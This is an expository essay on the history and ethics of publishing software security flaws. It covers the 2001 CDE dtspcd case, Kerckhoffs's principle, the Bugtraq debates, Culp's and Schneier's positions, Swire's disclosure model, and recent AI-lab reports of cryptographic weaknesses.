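# Full Disclosure, Secrecy and the Evidence on Publishing Security Flaws

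## How a software flaw is found, fixed and made public

A vulnerability is a mistake in a system that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another person's mail or taking over a machine. Whoever finds one can publish it, keep it secret, or tell the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) privately and publish later. Researchers, vendors and governments have argued over that choice for decades, because a description that helps an administrator protect a computer can also help an attacker break into it. People now have the same argument about ways to bypass the safeguards of AI models.

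### From mistake to repair

A vulnerability begins when a programmer makes a mistake and the vendor ships it without noticing. Jeremy Rauch pointed out in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999) that the flaw exists from then on, whether somebody finds it at once or ten years later. If the person who finds it reports it, the vendor investigates and writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. At some point somebody publishes a description of the flaw, and somebody, often a different person, writes an exploit, a working method or program that uses it. Users may or may not install the patch.

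The mistake in the software comes first, but the steps after it have no fixed order. Attackers sometimes have an exploit before the vendor knows about the flaw, which is then called a zero-day. The flaw can be made public before the patch is released, at the same time, or long after. Installation nearly always comes later than the patch. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) attributes this delay to customers having to act before a fix takes effect on their own machines. A company that runs its software on its own servers can often update most customers quickly, but the maker of an internet-connected appliance may have to replace the device.

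CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, is the oldest of the go-betweens. The US military's research agency had it set up in 1988, after a self-spreading program called the Morris worm ran through the early internet, and it has passed reports from finders to vendors ever since. Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, took the opposite approach. Rauch, whose company SecurityFocus maintained the list, described it as an open forum for details that had previously circulated only among small closed groups of experts.

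The CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a standard number, so that a vendor and an administrator can be sure they mean the same flaw. Numbering authorities issue the numbers, and a vendor can apply to become one. A bug bounty is a payment to someone who reports a flaw. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, suggests that vendors consider offering bounties or public credit to attract reports.

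### The case of CVE-2001-0803

A 2001 flaw in the Common Desktop Environment, a graphical interface that many Unix vendors shipped with their products, shows how untidy the sequence can get. One of the interface's background programs took requests over the network, ran with full administrator rights, and did not properly check the size of what it received. An attacker could use this mistake to run any program on the machine. Because the vendors had built on shared code, many products contained the same mistake.

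According to CERT/CC's *Buffer Overflow in CDE Subprocess Control Service* (2001), the center first received a report of the flaw in March 1999, and IBM believed it had fixed the problem in its own system around April of that year. The security company Internet Security Systems later reported the flaw again after its researcher Chris Spencer discovered it.

On 29 October 2001 CERT/CC notified eleven vendors. Eight of them had affected products: Caldera, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, SGI, Sun, Xi Graphics and The Open Group, which maintained the shared source code. OpenCVE's *CVE-2001-0803* (2002), a copy of the flaw's catalogue entry, shows that the CVE system reserved a number for it the same day. Those who knew of the flaw were now under an embargo, meaning they were to keep it from the public for a time. The tentative plan was to publish in December, according to Internet Security Systems'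 *Multi-Vendor Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in CDE Subprocess Control Service* (2001).

The secrecy lasted nine days, until Caldera published an announcement before most of the other vendors had patches ready. CERT/CC's *Common Desktop Environment (CDE) Subprocess Control Service dtspcd contains buffer overflow* (2001) gives 7 November as the date the flaw became public. CERT/CC and Internet Security Systems published advisories on 12 November. Most patches were still missing, so they told administrators to block outside access to the vulnerable program or switch it off.

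The vendors' response time depends on whether one counts statements or finished patches. All eight had given CERT/CC a statement by 12 November, 14 days after the notification, but many of the statements offered no finished patch. Sun and Hewlett-Packard were still writing patches, SGI was investigating, Compaq could not reproduce the problem, and IBM pointed to its work of 1999.

The repairs themselves took much longer:

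- Xi Graphics had a patch available by 15 November.
- SGI's patches appear under 3 December in CIAC's *Multiple Vendor CDE dtspcd Process Buffer Overflow* (2001), a bulletin that the US Energy Department's incident response team kept updating for months.
- Sun announced its patches on 8 January 2002, 71 days after the notification, though Oracle's *Patch-ID# 108363-02* (2001) shows that one of them carries the date 4 December.
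- Hewlett-Packard issued a first bulletin on 12 November and for a while offered temporary fix files. It announced proper patches for four releases of its system on 16 January and for two more on 20 February.
- Compaq, which never did reproduce the flaw, released a precautionary change on 17 April, after 170 days.

IBM re-examined its code, told CERT/CC that the fixes it had written three years earlier did not work, and wrote new ones. TriTeal, which had sold its own version of the software, could not respond because it had gone bankrupt in December 1999, so its customers had no vendor to provide a fix.

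After its November advisory, CERT/CC received reports that people were scanning the internet for the vulnerable program. On 14 January 2002, six days after Sun's announcement, it confirmed from network traffic recorded by the Honeynet Project that somebody was exploiting the flaw on Sun's Solaris systems. Installing the patch that week protected a system, but administrators who had put it off were still vulnerable, and attackers now had a working exploit. The time between a patch's release and its installation is called the patch gap.

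### What a patch gives away

Releasing a patch also reveals information about the flaw. The vendor has to change the faulty code to fix it, and everyone who receives the update gets the changed code. Someone who kept the old version can compare the two and find the few places where they differ. If the new version checks the length of a message where the old one did not, a skilled reader can tell what was wrong. This works even when the vendor never publishes its source code, because tools can compare the finished programs instruction by instruction.

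So a vendor cannot give customers a fix and keep the flaw entirely from attackers, but it can limit what it discloses. Some vendors fix a flaw without mentioning it in the new version's release notes, which is known as a silent fix. CISA and its partners advise against this because customers are far less likely to install an update when they have not been told what it is for. A milder option is to announce the flaw and the patch but withhold the technical details and any demonstration exploit. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls this limited disclosure. Until the fix has spread, it is meant to slow down attackers who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

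When several vendors' products have the same flaw because they share code, the first vendor to release a patch reveals clues about the flaw in the other products. This is largely why embargoes with a single publication date exist. These embargoes are fragile because each additional vendor that needs to know could publish early, by accident or otherwise.

### Who learns what, and when

The three practices at the centre of the dispute differ in who hears about a vulnerability first, how much the public learns, and when.

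| Practice | Who learns first | What the public learns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Everyone together; the vendor gets no warning, or less than a day | All details, often with a demonstration exploit | At once, whether or not a patch exists |
| Non-disclosure | The finder, and anyone the finder chooses to tell | Nothing | Never, unless someone leaks the flaw or finds it independently |
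| Coordinated disclosure | The vendor, sometimes through a go-between such as CERT/CC | Usually that the flaw exists and how to fix it; sometimes everything | On an agreed date, or when a deadline (commonly 90 days) runs out |

The terminology has caused some of the disagreement. People long called coordinated disclosure "responsible disclosure", which implies that anyone who does otherwise is irresponsible. CERT/CC considers that term too vague, because a finder who merely informs the vendor may not have done enough to get users a fix. It also says that the finder dictates the timetable under "responsible" disclosure, whereas the finder and the vendor negotiate it under coordinated disclosure. In practice the difference is small, because the finder may still publish everything if the negotiation fails.

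"Full disclosure" also has a looser sense. Rauch used it for any publication of a flaw's details, and he insisted that this was compatible with telling the vendor first. Bugtraq encouraged its posters to do so, and by his account many did. By the table's stricter definitions, those posters were practising coordinated disclosure and then publishing in full at the end. How much to publish and when to publish are separate decisions, and the fiercest disagreement is about publishing before a patch exists.

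Non-disclosure happens for very different reasons. A vendor may bind a researcher by contract to stay silent. An attacker keeps a flaw secret in order to use it. A finder who is busy and doesn't own the code may never get round to reporting the flaw, which CERT/CC treats as a normal outcome. In each case, other users of the software aren't told about the flaw.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the word "obscurity"

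People who argue for openness often appeal to a rule much older than software. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for any cipher that an army means to rely on for long. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material parts of a cipher (its tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices). He expressly excluded the key, which two correspondents share and use to unlock their messages. He made this distinction because an army has to give the apparatus to many people, any of whom might lose it in the next engagement, whereas the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like, which is his third requirement. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version: the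 security of a cipher should depend only on the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. He also argues more generally that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

People often condense this claim into the slogan "no security through obscurity", as Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* observes, but the slogan is less exact. Security through obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works or where it is weak. The slogan covers at least three kinds of hiding without distinguishing them.

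Every cipher depends on a secret key, and nobody objects to hiding it. If the key leaks, its owner picks a new one. Kerckhoffs warned against relying on a secret design, where outsiders are kept from knowing how the system works, since a design that leaks is slow and expensive to replace. His principle is that designers should build as though the enemy had the plans, which does not require them to publish the plans.

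Hiding a known flaw raises a different question, which is who else should hear about it before it is fixed. The second requirement does not settle this, and people who fully accept the principle can still disagree. A product with a serious vulnerability may well have failed Kerckhoffs's test already, but that does not show whether its users are safer if the flaw is announced today, in three months or never.

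Kerckhoffs supported publishing weaknesses. He complained that French experts were recommending ciphers for use in war that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He showed his readers how to attack such systems, and wrote that he did not think this made him a bad citizen. He defended this decision separately, on the grounds that he expected exposure to help the army, so his defence has to be judged as an argument about consequences.

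### Three questions of fact

The modern dispute is also largely about consequences. Rauch, an advocate of openness, conceded that publication puts dangerous code into careless hands. He pointed out that any answer is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same flaw had it stayed secret. The flaw of 2001 illustrates this difficulty at each point where the camps disagree.

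One disagreement is about whether publication makes vendors fix flaws faster. Caldera's announcement put the other vendors under pressure about a month earlier than planned. But Sun's patch dated December came in the month the embargo was due to end, and Compaq took until April. Nobody can tell from these dates whether the early publication made any vendor act faster.

They also disagree about whether publication brings more attacks. CERT/CC received the reports of scanning after the advisory. That timing fits equally well with attackers having learned of the flaw from the advisory and with administrators having only then learned what to look for.

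They also disagree about how long a flaw stays secret if nobody publishes it. Someone had reported this flaw in March 1999, 31 months before CERT/CC notified the vendors about it again. Silence during such a period does users little harm if attackers seldom find the same flaws as researchers, but if they often do, users are exposed the whole time and only their attackers know it.

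## The case for publishing everything at once

The argument for publishing security flaws is older than computers, and its supporters still quote a Victorian book about locks. It starts from the claim that criminals already know about the flaws being kept from the public. Software users later complained that vendors left flaws unfixed when nobody had made them public.

### The lock dispute of 1851

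The locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London in 1851 to represent an American firm at the Great Exhibition, and declared that the locks made in England up to then were easy to pick. On 22 July, in front of eleven witnesses, he opened a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in 25 minutes. Another famous maker, Bramah, had for years displayed a padlock in its shop window with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs picked it in 51 hours spread over 16 days, and three arbitrators awarded him the money.

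Some people thought Hobbs should have kept quiet. Churchill's *The spectacle of security* (2015) recounts that *The Times* worried a taste for lock-picking would spread among the wrong class of person, and that some journalists deliberately left out his methods. The best-known reply came two years later in Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which George Dodd compiled and Hobbs corrected in proof. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," they wrote, and already knew more about it than any book could teach them. They argued that honest people needed to know when a lock was weak, because dishonest people would be the first to exploit the weakness. They compared this to exposing how London dealers adulterated milk. Timid readers feared the exposure would teach adulteration, but the dealers already knew the tricks and only their customers learned anything.

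Hobbs and Dodd followed their own advice and explained, with drawings of the tools, how to open most of the better English locks. But they withheld one method that they thought "not advisable to publish", which might let a thief who could get at a certain new lock while it was open make a false key for it.

Exposure did prompt lockmakers to improve their locks. Chubb altered its lock after the picking method became known and brought out three improved designs. In an older story from the treatise, somebody advertised that he would open Bramah locks for owners who had lost their keys. Within days or weeks, a Bramah employee devised a change that made the locks much harder to pick. The advertisement revealed only that the locks could be opened, not how, so in that case publicity worked without any details. In 1851, however, Bramah wanted the details. Nobody had watched Hobbs at work, and the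 firm complained that it could not open its own lock even with what he had told it.

The claim that rogues already knew is doubtful. Churchill cites the safe-maker George Price, who made many enquiries in the 1850s and could not find one thief who had picked a good modern lock. A decade later Price went through 36 recent safe-breakings and found that only two involved picking. Burglars copied keys or used drills, and in the Cornhill burglary of 1865 they hammered wedges into a safe until they could wrench the door off. Publication seems to have done little harm, but mostly because thieves had easier ways in. Churchill adds that the contests kept manufacturers busy with locks, and they neglected their safes.

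The passage about rogues also found readers among computer security researchers. Matt Blaze, whose research on master keys had annoyed some locksmiths, put it online in 2003. In *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, Blaze presented it alongside a 1953 manual on opening safes whose authors asked readers to destroy the book once they had mastered it. He observed that the trade's reticence makes it hard for buyers to find out whether a lock has a known weakness.

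### Bugtraq and the slow vendors

In the early 1990s CERT/CC published a flaw only when a fix existed. By December 1994 many readers of the Bugtraq mailing list had lost patience with this policy. Jim Littlefield (1994), in *Re: Security through obscurity, etc.*, complained that users heard nothing until somebody broke into their site or CERT/CC announced, months or years later, that the vendor had a fix. He preferred 8lgm, a group known for posting flaws together with exploit scripts. An 8lgm post meant a scramble to disable or work around the faulty program, he wrote, "but at least I know if my systems are vulnerable".

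8lgm had just published advisories about flaws in the Unix system sold by the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO), and SCO released patches on 30 November. Christopher Klaus (1994) forwarded them to the list under the heading *Full Disclosure works, here's proof*, noting that less than a week had passed. Casper Dik (1994) asked in reply where the full disclosure had taken place. The question was fair, because the advisory text that Dave Brookshire (1994) quoted to the list shows that 8lgm had changed its policy and was withholding exploit details until a patch came out. Klaus answered that by full disclosure he had meant telling the world about the problem rather than a few organisations.

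Bela Lubkin of SCO gave better evidence than Klaus did. "We were slacking," he admitted, in a message that a subscriber called rick (1994) quoted back to the list. 8lgm had reported the flaws long before, and SCO had had more than enough time to fix them, but it began serious work on fixes for its customers only when 8lgm announced that it was going to publish. This is strong evidence against private reports with no deadline. However, SCO was responding to the announcement, before anybody had published anything.

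The hurry also had a drawback, since SCO described its patches as preliminary and not fully tested. Two days earlier Gene Spafford (1994), a computer scientist at Purdue University, had told the list that the only effect of full disclosure he had heard about from people at vendors was that it sometimes made them ship fixes with less testing. He wanted evidence rather than recollections, and in another message that day he sketched an experiment. Testers would take a number of flaws of similar type and severity, publish a random half in full, report the other half privately, and time the vendors' responses without letting the vendors know they were being tested.

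### What the argument assumes

Put together, the case for immediate publication has four premises:

- Attackers find flaws without help.
- Vendors neglect flaws that cost them nothing.
- Users who know about a flaw can protect themselves.
- People who build software learn from published flaws.

Elias Levy, Bugtraq's moderator, published one of the classic statements of the case in August 2001. Bruce Schneier, founder of the security company Counterpane, published another that November in answer to an essay by Microsoft's Scott Culp, and returned to the subject in 2007. Steven Bellovin and Randy Bush of AT&T wrote a third in 2002 as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. These statements rest on different premises, some stronger than others.

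**Attackers find flaws without help.** The Code Red worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and critics blamed the security company eEye, which had published a detailed advisory about that flaw. In *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001), written just after the worm spread, Levy answered that Code Red was based on an earlier worm, which had used another flaw in the same software, and that no details of that other flaw were public.

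One such case proves that attackers can learn of flaws without publication, but not how often they do. That frequency matters because publishing a flaw that nobody would have found for ten years can do users great harm. Spafford wrote in 1994 that there was no evidence that most attackers knew of these flaws before they were announced, and some partial evidence that they didn't. AI has since made it easier to find flaws that haven't been published. In May, Schneier (2026) described a "deluge" of vulnerabilities that AI models were finding and exploiting, and noted that one of the best models at this was available to the general public.

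**Vendors neglect flaws that cost them nothing.** Schneier relied most heavily on this argument. A flaw mainly hurts the people who use the software, so it is largely an externality, a cost that falls on somebody other than the company that could prevent it. Schneier wrote in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that a smart vendor treats vulnerabilities as a public relations problem, and users who want patches have to make that problem worse. By his account, researchers at first reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them. Researchers then announced flaws without the details, and vendors called them theoretical. He says vendors began fixing flaws only when researchers published everything.

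How far this holds depends on the vendor. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), Schneier granted that there would be a powerful argument for secrecy if companies acted on the belief that a bug becomes a bigger problem the longer it stays unfixed, but he thought history showed that they didn't. In 2007 he went further and called it a good idea to warn the vendor privately before publishing, but only while full disclosure remains the threat. David Miller had made the same point about the threat on Bugtraq in 1994, crediting 8lgm's success to a "credible threat" of disclosure.

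This concession weakens the case for publishing at once. The threat of publication works only if somebody is willing to publish and vendors believe it, but if the threat is enough, a researcher can give notice and wait. SCO's behaviour fits that reading better than it fits Klaus's.

**Users who know about a flaw can protect themselves.** According to Levy's subtitle, revealing the details of flaws "gives everyone a chance to close them". He noted that few makers of vulnerability scanners and intrusion detectors had added a check for the earlier, unpublished Microsoft flaw, so administrators who relied on those tools could not detect it. 8lgm's new policy caused a similar problem for a Bugtraq reader who signed himself der Mouse (1994). He ran NetBSD, a free version of Unix, and could not tell whether a newly announced mail flaw affected it, because the advisory didn't explain enough for him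 to test.

Readers like him could have used the details, but many administrators could not. Spafford, who taught people who ran major computer centres, wrote in a message of November 1994 that many of them did not know C, the language Unix is written in, were not allowed to install free software, and often weren't on the internet at all. Even experts need a fix or workaround to apply. According to a complaint that Jason Matthews (1994) quoted, one of the SCO advisories amounted to "There's a bug, no fix and no workaround". A user in that position can only disconnect the machine or keep running it and accept the risk. An early warning was useful for the Common Desktop Environment flaw of 2001 because administrators could switch off the faulty program.

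The premise therefore fails for any flaw that has neither a patch nor a workaround, unless users can do without the whole system. Schneier made an exception for roughly this situation in his 2001 essay. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody can easily fix the flaws and exploiting them would do serious harm.

**Builders learn from published flaws.** Bob Manson (1994) used to write replacements for standard Unix utilities. When people on Bugtraq discussed the mistakes that Sun and other vendors had made in a mail program, he could check his own software for them. A notice telling him to get a patch would have been useless, since no vendor was going to patch his code. Bill Nickless (1994) described what happens without such discussion. IBM had shipped a gaping hole that had long been fixed in other systems. When his colleagues blamed IBM, he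 asked them where an IBM engineer could have found a list of known holes, and they had no answer.

*Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) argued mainly against secrecy. Cryptographers had learned from long experience that open analysis finds weaknesses that a system's designers missed. The paper also gave an example of the harm secrecy can do, in which security professionals had withheld a weakness in the domain name system, which translates names such as a company's web address into the numbers that computers use. Attackers knew of the weakness long before most defenders did, and Bellovin and Bush thought the secrecy had probably delayed work on a cryptographic defence.

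This premise is the hardest to dispute, but it has little bearing on when to publish. A description teaches programmers just as much when it appears after the patch, and Spafford, the sceptic, favoured publishing details once a flaw had been fixed or had been known for a long time. The people harmed by waiting are those like Manson, who maintain their own version of the faulty code and have no vendor to protect them in the meantime.

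### Early access for a chosen few

As a compromise, critics of full disclosure proposed sharing the details within a closed group of vendors, security companies and experts, and telling the public only that a flaw exists. Levy thought a group that size was bound to leak. Some people who broke into computers also worked for the security companies that would join, and he listed flaws in Unix and Microsoft software that had leaked to the underground from smaller groups.

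He also asked who would be let in. The Internet Security Alliance, a scheme connected with CERT, sold advance notice of vulnerabilities for $2,500 a year, which an attacker with a business name, a post office box and a website could pay as easily as anyone. Schneier had similar doubts about CERT's practice of giving vendors 45 days while telling paying subscribers immediately. Manson's simpler objection was that somebody has to decide who is trustworthy, and everyone left out is worse off.

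Open-source software poses a further difficulty. Its developers publish their code, so every fix reveals the flaw to anyone who reads it. Levy concluded that a closed group would have to exclude these developers, along with those who write open-source security tools, because a tool's check for a flaw would also reveal it. Many developers would then learn about flaws in their own software later than their commercial rivals did.

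His point about fixes is sound but does not rule out a short embargo, since developers can write a fix in private and release it on an agreed day. flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure* includes a plea for patience from a participant in the 1994 debate who proposed something like this. He wanted maintainers of free software to get reports through CERT, as commercial vendors did, and to have time to distribute fixes. He conceded that releasing corrected source code was very close to disclosure, though not quite the same as posting a script that breaks in.

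### Exploit code and the unskilled attacker

The advocates disagree about that distinction. A Bugtraq reader called jsz (1994) wanted detailed information about every flaw but no break-in scripts, which in his view caused "nothing but chaos". Schneier wanted demonstration code, because a vendor can dismiss a description as theoretical and nobody can check a patch without trying the attack against it. Such a check would have helped with IBM's failed repair of 1999. But Schneier called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to hand out easy-to-use attack tools, though he admitted that the line between the two is blurred and that the difference is sometimes only marketing. Levy defended detailed advisories without taking a position on working code. Bellovin and Bush mentioned exploit code only as something that earns its author status among hackers.

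They also differ on warning the vendor. In 2001 Schneier would have given the vendor a few weeks, and Bellovin and Bush endorsed a "short but reasonable early warning". Under the strict definitions, both positions are forms of coordinated disclosure, and all three writers object mainly to secrecy with no end date. Of the four, Levy comes closest to defending publication to everyone at once.

Opponents replied that publication helps people attack systems through flaws they could never have found themselves. Oliver Friedrichs (1994) estimated roughly that perhaps one reader in ten could work out an attack from one of CERT's vague advisories, whereas a posted script would guarantee success to all ten. Leo Bicknell (1994) answered that one intruder is enough to wipe a machine. He argued that an intruder who could work out the attack alone would also be more dangerous, because he would be skilled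 enough to hide his tracks, while a novice with a script would probably make mistakes and get noticed. If somebody could break into his site, Bicknell wanted to know how, even if ten others learned it too.

That is a reasonable answer for a single alert administrator already targeted by a skilled attacker. It is much weaker for everybody else, because most sites never attract a skilled attacker, and the number of attackers largely determines how many sites get hit. Schneier accepted this part of the objection. When a programmer turns an attack into a tool that can be copied for free, people who don't understand the attack can carry it out, and Schneier reckoned that the danger then grows "by orders of magnitude". Hobbs's readers still had to learn a difficult manual skill and then use it in person at somebody's door.

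Schneier described the trade-off as a graph of danger against time, and called the area under the curve the window of exposure. Secrecy is meant to keep the danger low, while publication is meant to end it sooner. If publication makes a flaw ten times as dangerous until users have the patch, the area shrinks only if they get the patch in less than a tenth of the time it would otherwise take. He believed experience had settled the matter in favour of publication, but he gave no measurements of the danger or the time.

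Levy argued in eEye's defence that the details it published had made no difference. Code Red attacked the flaw by a more sophisticated method than the one in eEye's advisory, so he saw no sign that the worm's author had needed the advisory, and he thought Microsoft's own notice was just as likely to have prompted the worm. That inference is shaky, because the worm's author may have started from eEye's description and improved on it. If Levy was right, though, withholding details protects users less than it appears to, because a vendor that wants its customers to install a patch has to announce something, and that announcement can also prompt an attack.

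## The case for keeping flaws secret

The argument for secrecy starts with the claim that publishing flaws helps attackers who could never have found them on their own. Marcus Ranum, who had built some of the earliest commercial firewalls, charged at the Black Hat security conference in 2000 that researchers who published exploits in the name of openness were creating crowds of "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who ran other people's programs without understanding them. Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, made the argument at length the following year and cited five recent worms as evidence.

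### Culp against "information anarchy"

Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, wrote that the Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda worms had done billions of dollars of damage and that the security community had helped the people who wrote them. He used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for an exploit without regard for how people might use them. By his account, such instructions were widely available for every flaw the five worms used, and the worms followed the published techniques, with some reusing the same file names and identical exploit code.

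Copied code is better evidence than timing, since two programmers are unlikely to choose the same file names by chance. It shows where some worm writers got their material, but not that they would have failed without it. Culp didn't examine the worms individually, and his claim about techniques is hard to reconcile with Levy's report that Code Red used a more sophisticated method than the one in eEye's advisory.

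Culp then disputed the claim by advocates of full disclosure that details help administrators protect their systems. He answered that an administrator needs a patch or a workaround and can apply either without knowing how the flaw works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. This is true of most administrators when the patch works, but less true of people who maintain their own version of the code, or of IBM's customers in 1999, who had a patch that didn't work and no way to test it.

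Advocates of disclosure also said that publication frightens users into acting. Culp pointed out that vendors had released patches for the flaws long before the worms exploited them, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them. This is his best point, although worms are a biased sample. They draw attention to the flaws that users left unpatched, while nobody writes about attacks that failed because an alarming post prompted administrators to install the fix.

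Culp thought pressure on vendors would backfire. He wrote that if talking openly about flaws always led to attacks, vendors would have to find other ways to protect their customers, a statement Schneier took as a threat.

Culp's proposal was more moderate than his title. Researchers would report a flaw to the vendor, work with it on a patch, and then publish which products were affected, what damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. He thought they should build and release tools for detecting the flaw only if no one but a legitimate administrator could use them. Culp admitted that clever criminals would go on writing worms and hoped only to stop novices from doing so. Large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to a hostile article in The Register, *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001).

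### Three different claims

"Secrecy" covers at least three proposals, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Culp proposed announcing the flaw and the patch but withholding the exploit details. This is the easiest form of secrecy to defend, because most users could not have used the details anyway. Withholding them only delays attacks, since a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the patch and pass a finished tool to everybody else. The delay helps users who install the patch before that happens. AI models that can find and exploit vulnerabilities shorten the delay, because they supply some of the skill that novices lack.

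A more ambitious proposal is to keep the flaw's existence secret. Users then get no warning, so this makes sense only if a warning wouldn't help them and attackers are unlikely to find the flaw on their own (the evidence on that is in "How long a flaw can stay secret"). Schneier, a leading advocate of disclosure, accepted something like this when he made an exception for air traffic control flaws that nobody can easily fix. In his essay, Culp did not argue for hiding the existence of ordinary flaws, though critics often answered him as if he had.

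The remaining proposal is to design systems with obscurity as one layer of defense among several. A bank with good locks may decline to tell visitors where its alarm sensors are, and a company that patches its servers may hide which software they run. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the system would still be secure if the secret got out. Obscurity can stop a careless intruder or slow down a careful one. But it also keeps out friendly reviewers, and it does harm if the owner relies on it and neglects the other defenses.

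### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

The value of a hidden layer depends on what happens after somebody attacks it. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security at the White House until early 2001, began modeling this problem in a draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He later said in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004) that the draft "needed a lot of work". The finished model appeared in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004).

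Computer scientists say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say loose lips sink ships. Swire reconciled the two slogans by separating how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. Publishing a convoy's route helps the enemy a great deal and the convoy hardly at all. Publishing a program's source code may tell attackers little they couldn't find out anyway, while bringing in many people who can repair it. When disclosure helps both sides a lot, it may be best to share the information only with defenders, if someone can identify them.

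He then asked why hiding a defence so often works in the physical world and fails on computers. His answer uses five variables, which are easiest to see by comparing a pit covered with leaves on the path to a camp with a hidden defence inside a program that millions of people own.

| Variable | What it measures | Covered pit | Mass-market program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (E) | How often hiding the defence defeats an attacker who has never met it | Often | Sometimes |
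| Number of attacks (N) | How many times anyone will try | A few | Thousands or millions |
| Learning (L) | How much an attacker finds out from an attempt | Little, if he is lying in the pit | A great deal |
| Communication (C) | How much of that reaches other attackers | Little, unless someone gets back to tell them | Nearly all, once somebody posts it |
| Alteration (A) | How readily defenders can change the defence before the next attack | Readily, by digging elsewhere | Slowly, because every customer must install an update |

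Hiding is worth more when E and A are high, and less when N, L and C are high. A simple way to combine the variables is to treat L, C and A as probabilities. The chance that a single attack permanently spoils the secret is then s = L × C × (1 − A). The first attack fails with probability E, the second with probability E(1 − s), the third with probability E(1 − s)², and so on.

Suppose the pit stops 90% of the attackers who don't know about it, and three groups attack. Each group has a 50% chance of working out what happened and a 20% chance of getting word to the next group, and the defenders have a 50% chance of digging a new pit in time. Then s is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, and the pit stops about 2.6 of the three attacks on average.

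Now suppose the program's hidden defence has the same 90% but faces 10,000 attacks. Attackers learn the secret in nine attempts out of ten and pass it on half the time, and the vendor changes the defence in time only one time in ten. That makes s about 40%, and the hidden defence stops roughly two of the 10,000 attacks. The total can never exceed E/s, so even a defence that fooled every newcomer would stop only two or three attacks before the secret was out. The numbers are invented, but the result holds for any defence that many people attack and discuss, and that its owners can't quickly change.

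Swire announced the paper on the Full Disclosure mailing list, under the heading *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), and got a rough reception. He had concluded that computer security and physical security differ only in the usual values of the variables, not by logical necessity. Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity called this simply wrong. Aitel (2004) objected that the owner of a chair knows whether somebody stole it today, but the owner of a computer may not know whether somebody broke in. He added in *Security & Obscurity* (2004) that an attacker needs only one copy of a program, because he can run it as often as he likes on his own machine.

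Swire replied that attackers can't always study software in private, for example when it runs only on somebody else's system and they can't keep getting access to it. Aitel's point is decisive for software that anyone can buy, since an attacker can learn everything in private before making an attempt that a defender might notice. Secrecy is more useful for software that stays on its owner's servers, where a defender might notice an attacker's efforts to study it.

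The variables are also hard to measure. When the security specialist Adam Shostack reviewed the paper, Swire agreed that how much attackers learn from an attack (L) is often difficult to estimate. He thought surveillance was the one clear case for secrecy. A burglar who never notices a hidden camera learns nothing about it, so L stays near zero and the camera remains effective in later burglaries.

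### A weakness with no quick patch

Most of the debate assumes that a vendor can write a patch within weeks or months, but that isn't true of flaws made public in December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, so correcting a program's code won't remove them. Organisations have to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography. This newer family of methods was designed to withstand quantum computers, relies on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses.

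Anthropic had published separate findings on 30 November about lattice cryptography, one of the main foundations of the post-quantum methods. They described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that Anthropic showed those findings to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them for general scrutiny. Within a week of publishing them, Anthropic withheld the details of the other weaknesses, which affect methods that people use every day. The two companies said that the unpublished weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice work and leave the American post-quantum standards unaffected.

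The public knows only the outline of the unpublished findings. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He expected it to remain a matter for national security rather than a tool for criminals. Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the labs have not broken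 encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

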